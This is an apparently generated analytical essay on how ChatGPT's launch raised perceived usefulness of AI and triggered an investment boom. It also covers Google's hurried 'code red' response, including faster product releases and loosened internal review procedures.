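# Jumps in perceived usefulness as triggers of AI investment surges and races

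## How a jump in perceived usefulness could speed up AI progress

The AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT as a free web app at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. Little about that model was new. OpenAI had taken a model that finished training in early 2022 and trained it further for conversation. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, and described nearly the same training methods for both.

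The response was far larger than these changes would suggest. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits ChatGPT with starting a boom in which the AI-related sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew by about 70% a year. Spending on AI therefore changed more abruptly than the technology had. If a shift in belief can move that much money, it might also bring advanced AI sooner, or shorten the final period before it arrives, even while the models improve gradually.

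### Capability, perception and takeoff

Capability means what a model can do when someone uses it well, as measured by tests. Perceived usefulness means what users, executives and investors believe a system is worth. The two usually move together, but making a product easier to use can change what people think of it without making it more capable. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, found in two studies that people's use of a system went up with how easy they found it, and more strongly with how useful they found it. His regressions suggested that ease of use may increase use by leading people to regard a program as more useful. The evidence is correlational and decades old, but it fits the case of adding a chat window to an existing type of model fairly well.

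Baby carrots, which are cut from mature carrots, are an everyday example. *Factors Affecting Carrot Consumption in the United States* (Lucier and Lin, 2007) traces them to a California grower who in 1986 wanted to avoid wasting broken and misshapen carrots. Farmers now plant an ordinary variety closely so that it grows thin, and processors cut and polish it into small pieces. Shoppers paid $0.99 a pound for baby carrots, against $0.66 for whole carrots. Americans went from using 9.5 pounds of carrots per person in 1986 to 18.2 pounds in 1997, and the industry built expensive processing plants to keep up.

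Two features of the example carry over to AI. A jump in perceived usefulness need not be a mistake, since the convenience that attracted shoppers was a real benefit. The surge also did not last in full, with Lucier and Lin forecasting 11.8 pounds for 2006. That fall is hard to interpret, because USDA Economic Research Service's *Rising consumption of carrots over the past century influenced by fresh-cut technology* suggests that lighter packs may have displaced heavier whole carrots and that processors may have reduced waste. The tonnage could therefore have dropped even if people were just as keen on carrots.

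Inputs are the money, chips, energy and skilled labour that go into building AI. One of the most important is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from economically important to able to do all cognitive work, and a steeper takeoff is a shorter one. Writers differ on when it starts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate that this would take 1.5 years if developers go at full speed. The group's starting point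 comes well after AI has become economically important, so the 1.5 years cover only the end of takeoff in the broader sense.

A capability discontinuity is a sudden gain in capability far above the earlier trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on the researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, describes one way this could happen, in which a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond without intermediate steps. Perceived usefulness can jump without such an insight, and spending can rise suddenly even while test scores improve smoothly.

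### The four links

The claim that such a jump speeds up AI progress is a causal chain:

1. Perceived usefulness jumps, by more than capability does.
2. Firms and investors commit more money, or release their own systems sooner than they had planned.
3. These commitments turn into more chips, staff and training compute.
4. Capabilities then improve faster than they would have otherwise.

The counterfactual effect of a jump in perceived usefulness matters most, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the jump. A release can precede a boom and still have a small counterfactual effect.

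### Where the chain can break

The most basic difficulty in crediting ChatGPT with the investment boom is that the money might have come anyway. CIO Dive quotes John Dinsdale, an analyst who tracks the hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres), as saying that their capital expenditure has "ballooned" since ChatGPT. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. But Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* measures from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and finds growth of 70% a year from then, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. The two releases were less than four months apart, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the chat interface from that of the better model. If GPT-4 would have attracted investors by itself, ChatGPT only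 brought the boom forward by a few months.

Even if the money is additional, it may go to products rather than research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models AI development, divides compute among serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Its baseline gives half to capability research and 5% to safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Across the whole industry, the share used for things other than research is probably larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. Much of the remainder ran cloud services and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Some of the spending on products helps research later, because revenue from customers buys more compute. But total AI spending still overstates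 how much goes into developing the next model.

A shortage of chips can also limit how much computing the extra money buys. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, both needed to make AI chips, limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the volume of text customers want models to process appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process it, and that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A buyer whose budget grew by 30% over those months could therefore buy no more computing than before. Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, but if installation takes one quarter, only about 16 million were running.

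Economists model this friction as an adjustment cost, a loss that grows with the speed of the build-out. In one illustrative setting of *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, investors who try to add as much compute in a year as already exists lose about 70% of their money to adjustment costs. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, but it is plausible that money spent in a sudden surge buys less than the same amount spent at a steady pace.

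Finally, more research compute may bring less and less additional progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* writes the pace of capability as

pace = φ(F) × x^ε

where x is the compute that goes to research, F is the current level of capability, φ(F) is how productive research is with models of that level, and ε says how strongly the pace responds to compute. The paper sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. There is a force in the other direction, because φ rises with F: better models help with the research that produces their successors, and an early gain therefore carries forward. How the two balance is an open question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leans towards caution, and warns that developers may need ever-larger investments to keep capabilities improving at the same rate. It puts the compute for a current frontier training run at about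 $500 million and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion.

These losses compound. Suppose a developer doubles its budget from 100 to 200 after a competitor's success, but would have raised it to 150 anyway. Its budget is then a third higher than it would have been. If the rush makes chips 10% more expensive, its compute is only about 21% higher. If it also moves some compute to customers, so that research gets 45% instead of 50%, research compute is only 9% higher. With ε at one half, research goes about 4% faster. These inputs are invented, apart from ε, which is itself an assumption, and more favorable ones would give a larger speedup. But a reported doubling of spending can plausibly speed up research by only a few percent.

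### Level, growth rate and pull-forward

A large counterfactual effect on spending can follow different patterns over time, with different consequences for takeoff. In the table below, a release in year 1 makes AI look much more useful. Without the release, annual spending would have doubled every year, starting from 100.

| Annual spending | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
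| No jump in perception | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| One-time rise in level | 100 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Lasting rise in growth rate | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
| Pull-forward, paid back later | 100 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,600 |

With a one-time rise in level, spending is twice as high from year 1 onwards but still doubles every year. With a lasting rise in the growth rate, spending triples every year. In a pull-forward, investors move 100 of spending from year 3 to year 1.

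Suppose, as a crude simplification, that takeoff begins when annual spending reaches 400 and ends when it reaches 1,600. Without the jump, takeoff runs from year 2 to year 4. The rise in level makes it start and end a year earlier, so its length doesn't change. The rise in the growth rate shortens it from two years to about one and a quarter. The pull-forward leaves both the start and end dates unchanged.

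A lasting rise in growth makes takeoff steeper whenever it comes, but a temporary or one-time surge does so only if it arrives during takeoff. For example, if the rise in level comes in year 3, after takeoff has begun, spending goes straight from 400 to 1,600 and takeoff lasts one year instead of two. A large enough pull-forward could do the same if the cutback comes after takeoff ends. A one-time rise before takeoff brings advanced AI sooner but doesn't make the approach to it steeper.

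It is hard to tell which of these shapes a boom will take while it is under way. Nvidia's fourfold year followed by steady 70% growth looks like a rise in level, but 70% might be faster than the growth before ChatGPT, and only a comparison with the earlier years can settle that. A pull-forward becomes visible only when spending later drops. S&P Global (2026) describes past investment cycles in which spending overshoots, the return on the next project falls below the cost of financing it, and a period of lower investment follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly raises the possibility that AI companies will cut back sharply if revenue disappoints, which would slow the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

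When a surge brings AI spending forward, the later drop in spending does not undo all of its effect, because the chips already bought keep running. But AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's figures, so money spent a year early buys roughly a quarter less computing power. The size of the economy also limits how long spending can keep growing at a faster rate. AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and Epoch AI doubts that it could keep more than doubling annually unless AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

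### Questions to put to each case

Testing the chain on a particular release means establishing first what changed in capability, then what changed in perception. The release should be compared with the best model already available, including models that few people had tried, because a large gain on tests would make the reaction much less puzzling. Downloads, share prices and executives' statements are all evidence of a change in perception, but they reflect the beliefs of different people.

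It also matters who reacted, because a handful of executives, rather than millions of new users, decide whether to order data centres. Measuring how fast inputs increased requires separate dates for pledges, purchases and working chips, since an announcement takes a day and a chip order may take months to fill. Spending that rose within weeks of a release may come from a budget that a board approved long before.

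Other causes could explain the same events. A stronger model may already have been close to release, chips may have become cheaper, or a rival may have changed course for unrelated reasons.

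## ChatGPT's release and why the response was so large

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

ChatGPT descends from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that GPT-3 could write fluently on almost any subject, but that OpenAI found it tricky to get exactly what a user wanted out of it. This was difficult because training on raw text teaches a model to continue a document, and the most likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question.

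OpenAI's first remedy was InstructGPT, released in January 2022, according to Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people first write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. People then rank several of the model's own answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

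OpenAI applied this procedure to conversations to make ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on replies that a model suggested. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogue form. It then took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated alternatives to it and asked trainers to rank them. It repeated this process several times. OpenAI had started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, an update of GPT-3 that it had not announced before that week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022).

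Two days before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI gave developers access to a closely related model. It released text-davinci-003, which belonged to the same GPT-3.5 series, on 28 November 2022 through its API (application programming interface), which lets an outside program send text to a model and get a reply for a fee. The new model could handle more complex instructions than earlier ones. According to the data company Scale, quoted in VentureBeat (2022), text-davinci-003 used full RLHF, while its predecessor had learned only from human demonstrations and highly rated samples.

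ChatGPT added training for dialogue, a free web page and memory within a conversation. To provide the memory, the program simply passed the earlier messages to the model along with each new one, so a user could ask a follow-up question or object to an answer. A developer could have built the same thing on top of the API, but ChatGPT made it available to people without programming skills.

### A release with low expectations

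OpenAI did not set out to make a hit product. A team began building the chatbot in early 2022, expecting conversations to supply constant feedback for improving the underlying models. According to Kahn, testers liked it less than OpenAI had hoped because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make specialist chatbots for particular professions but struggled, partly because it lacked the right data.

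The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report that OpenAI shelved the general chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and reversed course in November, at most a month before the launch, although the model itself was much older. By the time of the reversal, the specialist versions had failed to catch on inside the company, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made generative AI popular. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told *Forbes* that nobody on the team had found the chatbot really useful (Willison, 2025). OpenAI was also raising money at the time, and some observers suspected a connection, but the company told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

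The launch was correspondingly modest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called ChatGPT an early demo and a research release when he announced it on Twitter. OpenAI's post invited users to report problems and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for feedback. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Others ran a betting pool on how many people would try the chatbot in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quotes. The actual number passed one million in five days. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the response.

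Some of this evidence comes from interviews given after ChatGPT succeeded, when the story of an unloved side project was appealing to tell. But the launch post and Altman's messages were written on launch day, and they read like the announcement of an experiment. OpenAI's staff knew better than anyone what the model could do, so their surprise suggests that capability was a poor guide to public reaction.

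### How many people used it

OpenAI said ChatGPT reached one million users in five days. Brockman announced the figure on Twitter, and AIwire had reported it by 6 December. Nobody outside the company could check it, but OpenAI could count users directly because they had to open an account. Facebook took ten months to reach a million, according to Kahn.

The more famous figure, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, is an outside estimate. Analysts at the bank UBS based it on web traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives the underlying figure of 123 million unique visitors in a month, up 116% from the month before. That growth implies about 57 million in December, which matches the first-month total in Engadget's *ChatGPT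 reportedly reached 100 million users in January*.

Counts of unique visitors can overstate the number of users, however. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), people needed an account to use ChatGPT until April 2024, so someone who opened the page, saw the login form and left would be a visitor who had never used the chatbot. So would someone who found the service overloaded, which happened often enough in January that Similarweb's analyst remarked on it. A person who used both a phone and a laptop might count twice. Similarweb also cautions that its data include estimates and extrapolations.

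Visits are also easy to confuse with visitors. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (Carr) reports 28 million visits from 15.7 million unique visitors on 31 January, so counting visits as visitors nearly doubles the audience. A similar confusion may explain Similarweb's figure of 266 million "total users" since launch, which Wodecki also reports, because the visitor counts for December and January add up to only about 180 million, even if nobody visited in both months.

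The claim that ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier consumer application also rests on a loose comparison. UBS compared ChatGPT with TikTok, which took nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. People had to install those apps on a phone, whereas visiting ChatGPT's web page took one click. Even a large error would not change the basic conclusion, though. If only half of January's visitors typed a message, about 60 million people used it.

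Some of those people were probably curious rather than convinced. Altman said in January that such systems impress people in the first demonstration and show their weaknesses by the hundredth use. But traffic was still growing by 3.4% a day in the month to early February, and by July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, although by then it ran on much better models.

The first users were also unusual. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI and could use its internal records, found that about 80% of active users in the first few months had typically masculine first names, counting only users whose names indicated a gender. Similarweb listed developer software, computers and technology among visitors' main interests. The early surge is therefore mainly evidence about people who were already close to the technology industry. That may have made it more influential, since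 many of the people who decide how to spend technology budgets have social and professional ties to them.

### Why GPT-3 did not set off the boom

GPT-3 was a much larger technical step than ChatGPT. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Yet OpenAI published the paper without a blog post or a press campaign, and Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that most commentators found GPT-3 disappointing and thought it absurd to build such a large model for moderate gains on tests.

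Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, was an early champion of building larger models, so he may remember the scoffing more vividly than others do. Still, OpenAI's revenue supports his account. More than two years after GPT-3, the company's projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million from all its products, including tools for writing code and generating images, according to documents that Kahn saw. With ChatGPT to attract customers, OpenAI forecast $200 million for 2023.

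GPT-3's skeptics had a point about the tests, which makes it harder to say how large a jump in capability the model was. Gwern argued that the benchmark graphs missed much of what GPT-3 could do and that people had to read its writing to appreciate it. Very few people did, and those who read the paper saw scores. Two years later, visitors to ChatGPT's web page could see it answer their own questions.

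In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with "timelines measured in months". He feared that the world was in an overhang, which he defined as a period when people could already build transformative AI but had not done so because nobody had realised it was possible.

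Jones's argument was mostly about money. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, a combined total of very roughly $100 billion a year. A billion-dollar project would take about 1% of that. Jones thought executives only had to stop treating language processing as charming basic research and start asking when it would turn a profit.

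Jones also considered the obstacles. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, and linking hundreds of thousands of chips might prove difficult. Researchers expected the known relationship between computing and performance to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a full day). Jones inferred from the cost of GPT-3 that a petaflop/s-day cost about $1,000, so reaching that point would cost about $10 million, far less than the companies could afford. He was more worried about chips. GPT-3 had needed about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a project 100 times the size would take a whole quarter's output, and several at once could exhaust the supply. He doubted that manufacturers could increase production within months.

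Nothing of that size had appeared by the spring of 2021, when Jones conceded that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He had assumed his reaction to GPT-3 was fairly typical, but it was an outlier, and the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder to persuade than he had thought. He still believed companies could afford far larger projects.

A commenter on Jones's post had suggested that the rivals might not act because neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed that making simple models larger would be enough. Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, was too focused on practical uses, the commenter wrote, and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, expected to reproduce the human brain module by module. When someone asked again two years later, the answer was that both had moved enormously towards larger models since May 2020. GPT-3 may well have helped to change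 researchers' minds, but this took years and happened mostly out of public view.

Jones was right about how much room training runs had to grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million, a hundred times GPT-3's $5 million. Spending took more than five years to grow that much, but the number of operations grew a hundredfold sooner because chips became cheaper.

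Jones was also right that the decisive change would be in executives' thinking. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, citing Bloomberg, reports that after ChatGPT's release Google ordered staff to add generative AI within months to all its products with more than a billion users. In 2020 Jones had expected companies to react this quickly, though with giant training runs rather than products. Their unused capacity had also grown since then. Companies already had spare money in 2020, and by late 2022 they also had capable models that most of the public had never tried.

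### Weighing the explanations

Free access and an easy interface are the most obvious explanations, and comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 is close to a natural experiment. The two models came from the same series and had similar training. OpenAI offered text-davinci-003 to paying developers and ChatGPT to anyone with a browser, and only ChatGPT drew millions of people. The comparison is imperfect because text-davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT and lacked its special training for dialogue. But InstructGPT had been available since January, and OpenAI's revenue stayed small.

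The chat window cannot have been enough, however, since the early testers had one and were unimpressed. They lacked other people's examples. Within a day of the public launch, users had asked ChatGPT to debug code, invent a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies and write a script for *Seinfeld*. In an interview quoted by Willison, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of conversations. These screenshots gave newcomers ideas for things to try. Charging for ChatGPT would probably have slowed this down, because few people pay for a tool before they know what it is for.

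ChatGPT was also better at dialogue than InstructGPT. OpenAI illustrated this by asking both models about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer treated the visit as real and described how excited Columbus was. ChatGPT answered that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose this example, so it shows the model at its best. In the same launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that rewording a question could turn a refusal into a correct reply.

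ChatGPT's safeguards may have mattered as much as the quality of its answers. Meta had recently released a public demo of its language model Galactica, which produced antisemitic text. When VentureBeat's reporter asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes on launch day, she was pleased to find that it had some safeguards. A model with weaker safeguards, offered free on a web page, might have caused a scandal instead of a boom. Dialogue training was therefore probably necessary for the response to ChatGPT, but the improvement over models already on sale seems too small to explain why the response was so large.

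The remaining explanation is that the public had not realized how capable language models had become. The models had been improving since 2020, but most people had never used one, or knew only the clumsy chatbots of earlier years. When they tried ChatGPT, they saw more than two years of progress at once. This would explain why those who had followed the technology most closely were the least impressed. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said that the staff worked with the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders.

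These explanations work together. People's beliefs about AI lagged behind what it could do, and the size of that lag determined how surprised they could be. The free web page let millions of them be surprised at once. These two factors seem to matter most because they differed most from what OpenAI already offered, so another release could have had a similar effect. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 when ChatGPT took off, and a polished free product built on it would have revealed an even wider gap between what people believed and what AI could do.

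The lag in belief explains the public's reaction better than it explains the reaction of OpenAI's rivals. Google had chatbots that it had not released, and its managers already knew what a language model could do. But they could not have known before ChatGPT's release how many people wanted to use a chatbot, and OpenAI did not know either.

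## Google's internal alarm and what it changed

### The chatbots Google held back

Google had worked on chatbots for most of a decade before ChatGPT. The most important one began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It was first called Meena. A Google research paper publicly introduced it in 2020 and reported that it was trained on 40 billion words of social-media conversation. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals), then joined the project. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications).

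The team repeatedly asked to let outsiders try Meena. Managers refused even a limited release because Meena did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020. Some employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not allow a public demo. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise them a release. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.

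Google may have come close to releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed after he claimed that the model was sentient, said Google considered a release at its annual conference that month but decided against it when his claims began to cause controversy inside the company. Lemoine was in dispute with Google, so his account warrants some caution.

Google had commercial worries as well as safety concerns. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman recalls that about half of his colleagues at Google were "brutal skeptics" who expected LaMDA to keep inventing facts and to undermine the search business. Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft and has little reason to flatter Google, but the fear he describes makes financial sense. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, and people have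 less reason to click on an advertisement when a chatbot answers their question in a few sentences.

Google's own explanation was that a research prototype is far from a reliable product. Some testers would have agreed. The novelist Robin Sloan tried a Google writing assistant before ChatGPT came out and soon decided it was of little use to him, according to Fortune (2023).

One popular question at a staff meeting in early December 2022 was whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that the company had similar capabilities but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust its answers. Entrepreneur quotes Dean as saying that "reputational risk" obliged Google to move "more conservatively than a small startup". Dean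 also acknowledged that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have" (9to5Google, 2022). Two weeks later, Google no longer appeared willing to wait.

### The alarm of December 2022

On 21 December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red", though the article gives no source for that phrase. Citing a memo and an audio recording they had obtained, they wrote that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat. Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content) and other departments to develop and release AI products until its conference in May.

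ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* includes more of the recording. Executives said Google intended to offer LaMDA to other companies as a cloud service. They also discussed limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and warning them that the technology could produce false or offensive statements. One executive said smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools. At this stage Google was reassigning staff and changing release dates, and these accounts don't mention new money or larger training runs.

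A second New York Times report, also carried by Deccan Herald, followed in January 2023. It relied mainly on a slide presentation, and also on two people with knowledge of the plans. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. A panel of senior executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council, had met to discuss the company's AI projects less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

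The slides also showed that Google had become more willing to take risks. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search demonstration, but for other products the company would accept a lower standard and try to curb problems such as hateful or false output rather than prevent them. According to The Decoder, Google wanted to "recalibrate" how much risk it took in releasing AI and created a faster approval route called the "Green Lane." Android Authority describes the Green Lane as a way to push the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly.

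Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, also returned to product discussions. In December they held several meetings with executives, reviewed the AI strategy and approved plans for chatbot features in search, according to two people who were not allowed to discuss the meetings. Brin became more involved, and by mid-2023 he was at Google's campus three to four days a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ChannelNews' *MWC*.

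Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts in the same month that the plans for 20 products became public, blaming a slowing economy and its own pandemic hiring spree. Google was therefore redirecting staff while its workforce shrank. The alarm may also have affected fewer employees than the headlines implied. According to The Decoder, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had mainly encouraged staff to test its AI products internally, and that employees outside the relevant projects would not spend extra time on AI. An anonymous employee described the many new projects as throwing spaghetti at the wall.

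### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google first gave Bard to a group of "trusted testers". It told Fox Business that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. This is the company's clearest statement that public enthusiasm, rather than an improvement in the model, had brought a release forward.

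The launch of Bard went badly. Pichai had suggested that Bard could explain discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to a child (Fortune, 2023). In an advertisement, Bard then credited that telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a different telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, when the error became widely known and Google showed Bard again at an event in Paris.

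The loss is a poor measure of how much less useful Google's technology had become. Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual errors, and by May Alphabet's share price was back to its level when Microsoft announced its plans, according to Fortune (2023). Investors seem to have been guessing who would win a race, and they changed their guess within three months. But the fall put pressure on Google's managers. Mollman (2023) describes a meeting in early March at which employees, after what he calls a "demoralizing" demo, pressed Pichai to explain the company's plans for AI and search.

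Bard, the first product of Google's alarm, opened to the public later that month and got a lukewarm response. It ran on a small, efficient version of LaMDA. In an interview on Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), Pichai compared it to a souped-up Honda Civic in a race with more powerful cars. He said Google had more capable models but was holding them back until it was sure it could handle them well. So the hurry affected Google's releases more than its research.

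Work on Bard nevertheless moved much faster than was normal at Google. People who had worked on the team told The Information that managers expected "Bard speed". A legal review could be done in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. The team grew to several hundred people.

### The merger and the first Gemini models

In April 2023 Alphabet merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The AI commentator Bouchard says the two had operated separately for almost a decade, and calls the merger the most important structural decision of Google's response. Google Brain had done much of the work on language models, while people inside the company had typically seen DeepMind as a place for ideas without direct use in Google's products.

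The merger was the first step that clearly affected the people who develop new models. It may also have pooled computing resources, since one laboratory training one flagship model needs fewer chips than two laboratories each training their own. In February, two months before the merger, Alphabet had announced that it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", the category for long-term ventures, because other businesses were now using DeepMind's technology (Fortune, 2023). Integration was therefore under way before the merger, but still after ChatGPT's release.

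The first Gemini model arrived in December 2023, a year after the alarm. In *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, Goldman (2025) describes the debut as tentative. Faster releases then brought some of the embarrassment that Dean had warned about. Google faced an outcry over historically inaccurate images, and its Gemini-powered search summaries advised people to eat glue and rocks.

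### How good the evidence is

Pichai said in the *Hard Fork* interview that he "did not issue a code red", though he had asked teams to move with urgency and other people had probably sent emails that used the phrase. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) accordingly attributes the declaration to "someone in management". The newspaper's own January report had attributed it to Pichai, as did Goldman's headline in 2025. The table shows what changed and how well the evidence supports each claim.

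| Reported change | What moved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teams work on AI products until May 2023 | People | Press report that drew on a memo and a recording; Pichai confirms the urgency |
| More than 20 products in 2023 | Release dates | Slides and two unnamed people |
| Lower safety standard outside search | Review procedures | Slides |
| Green Lane | Review procedures | Press reports; Pichai defends removing bottlenecks |
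| Founders join strategy meetings | Senior attention | Two unnamed people; Pichai confirms |
| One-day legal reviews for Bard | Review procedures | Unnamed members of the team |
| Brain and DeepMind merge | People, probably computing | Company announcement |
| Pichai personally declares a "code red" | None by itself | Press reports; Pichai denies it |

Pichai's confirmations are stronger evidence than his denial. He had no obvious reason to admit calling in Page and Brin, which he said he did because the moment was exciting. A chief executive does have a reason to reject a phrase that suggests panic, especially when the interviewers also ask whether safety checks still apply. Pichai answered that question by saying that efficiency was different from bureaucracy and that safety work mattered more than before, but he did not say that reviews still took as long.

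### What Google would have done anyway

Several items in the plans predated the alarm. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, said the company had been demonstrating search with generative AI internally since early 2022. Li notes in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* that Google had already described some of its image generators and planned to offer them in AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out prototypes. The annual conference in May had a fixed date. Google had also scheduled the February event in Paris before Bard, although it said it had intended to talk about regional search features there.

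Some of the 20 products on the list also look like existing projects. The review council discussed plans for the May conference within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, too soon for teams to have started many of the products from scratch. The slides included a wallpaper maker for phones, a tool for trying on clothes and a feature that creates backgrounds for YouTube videos. None of these seems like an answer to ChatGPT. A company under pressure to show that it is active in AI has good reason to list such projects together.

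The changes to deadlines and approval procedures are harder to explain without ChatGPT. Dean was still defending caution in early December, and within weeks Google was lowering its standards for some releases. In a 2025 interview that Goldman quotes, Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because the product still had many problems.

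If that is right, ChatGPT pulled Google's release forward by a few months. But the estimate is convenient for Pichai, because it makes Google look nearly ready instead of unwilling. The company had turned down requests to release the chatbot since 2020 and might have continued to do so for longer. Even without ChatGPT, though, Microsoft could have put GPT-4 into Bing in the spring of 2023, and Google would then have faced a similar threat. ChatGPT therefore probably sped up Bard's release by a matter of months, whether Google was nearly ready or unwilling.

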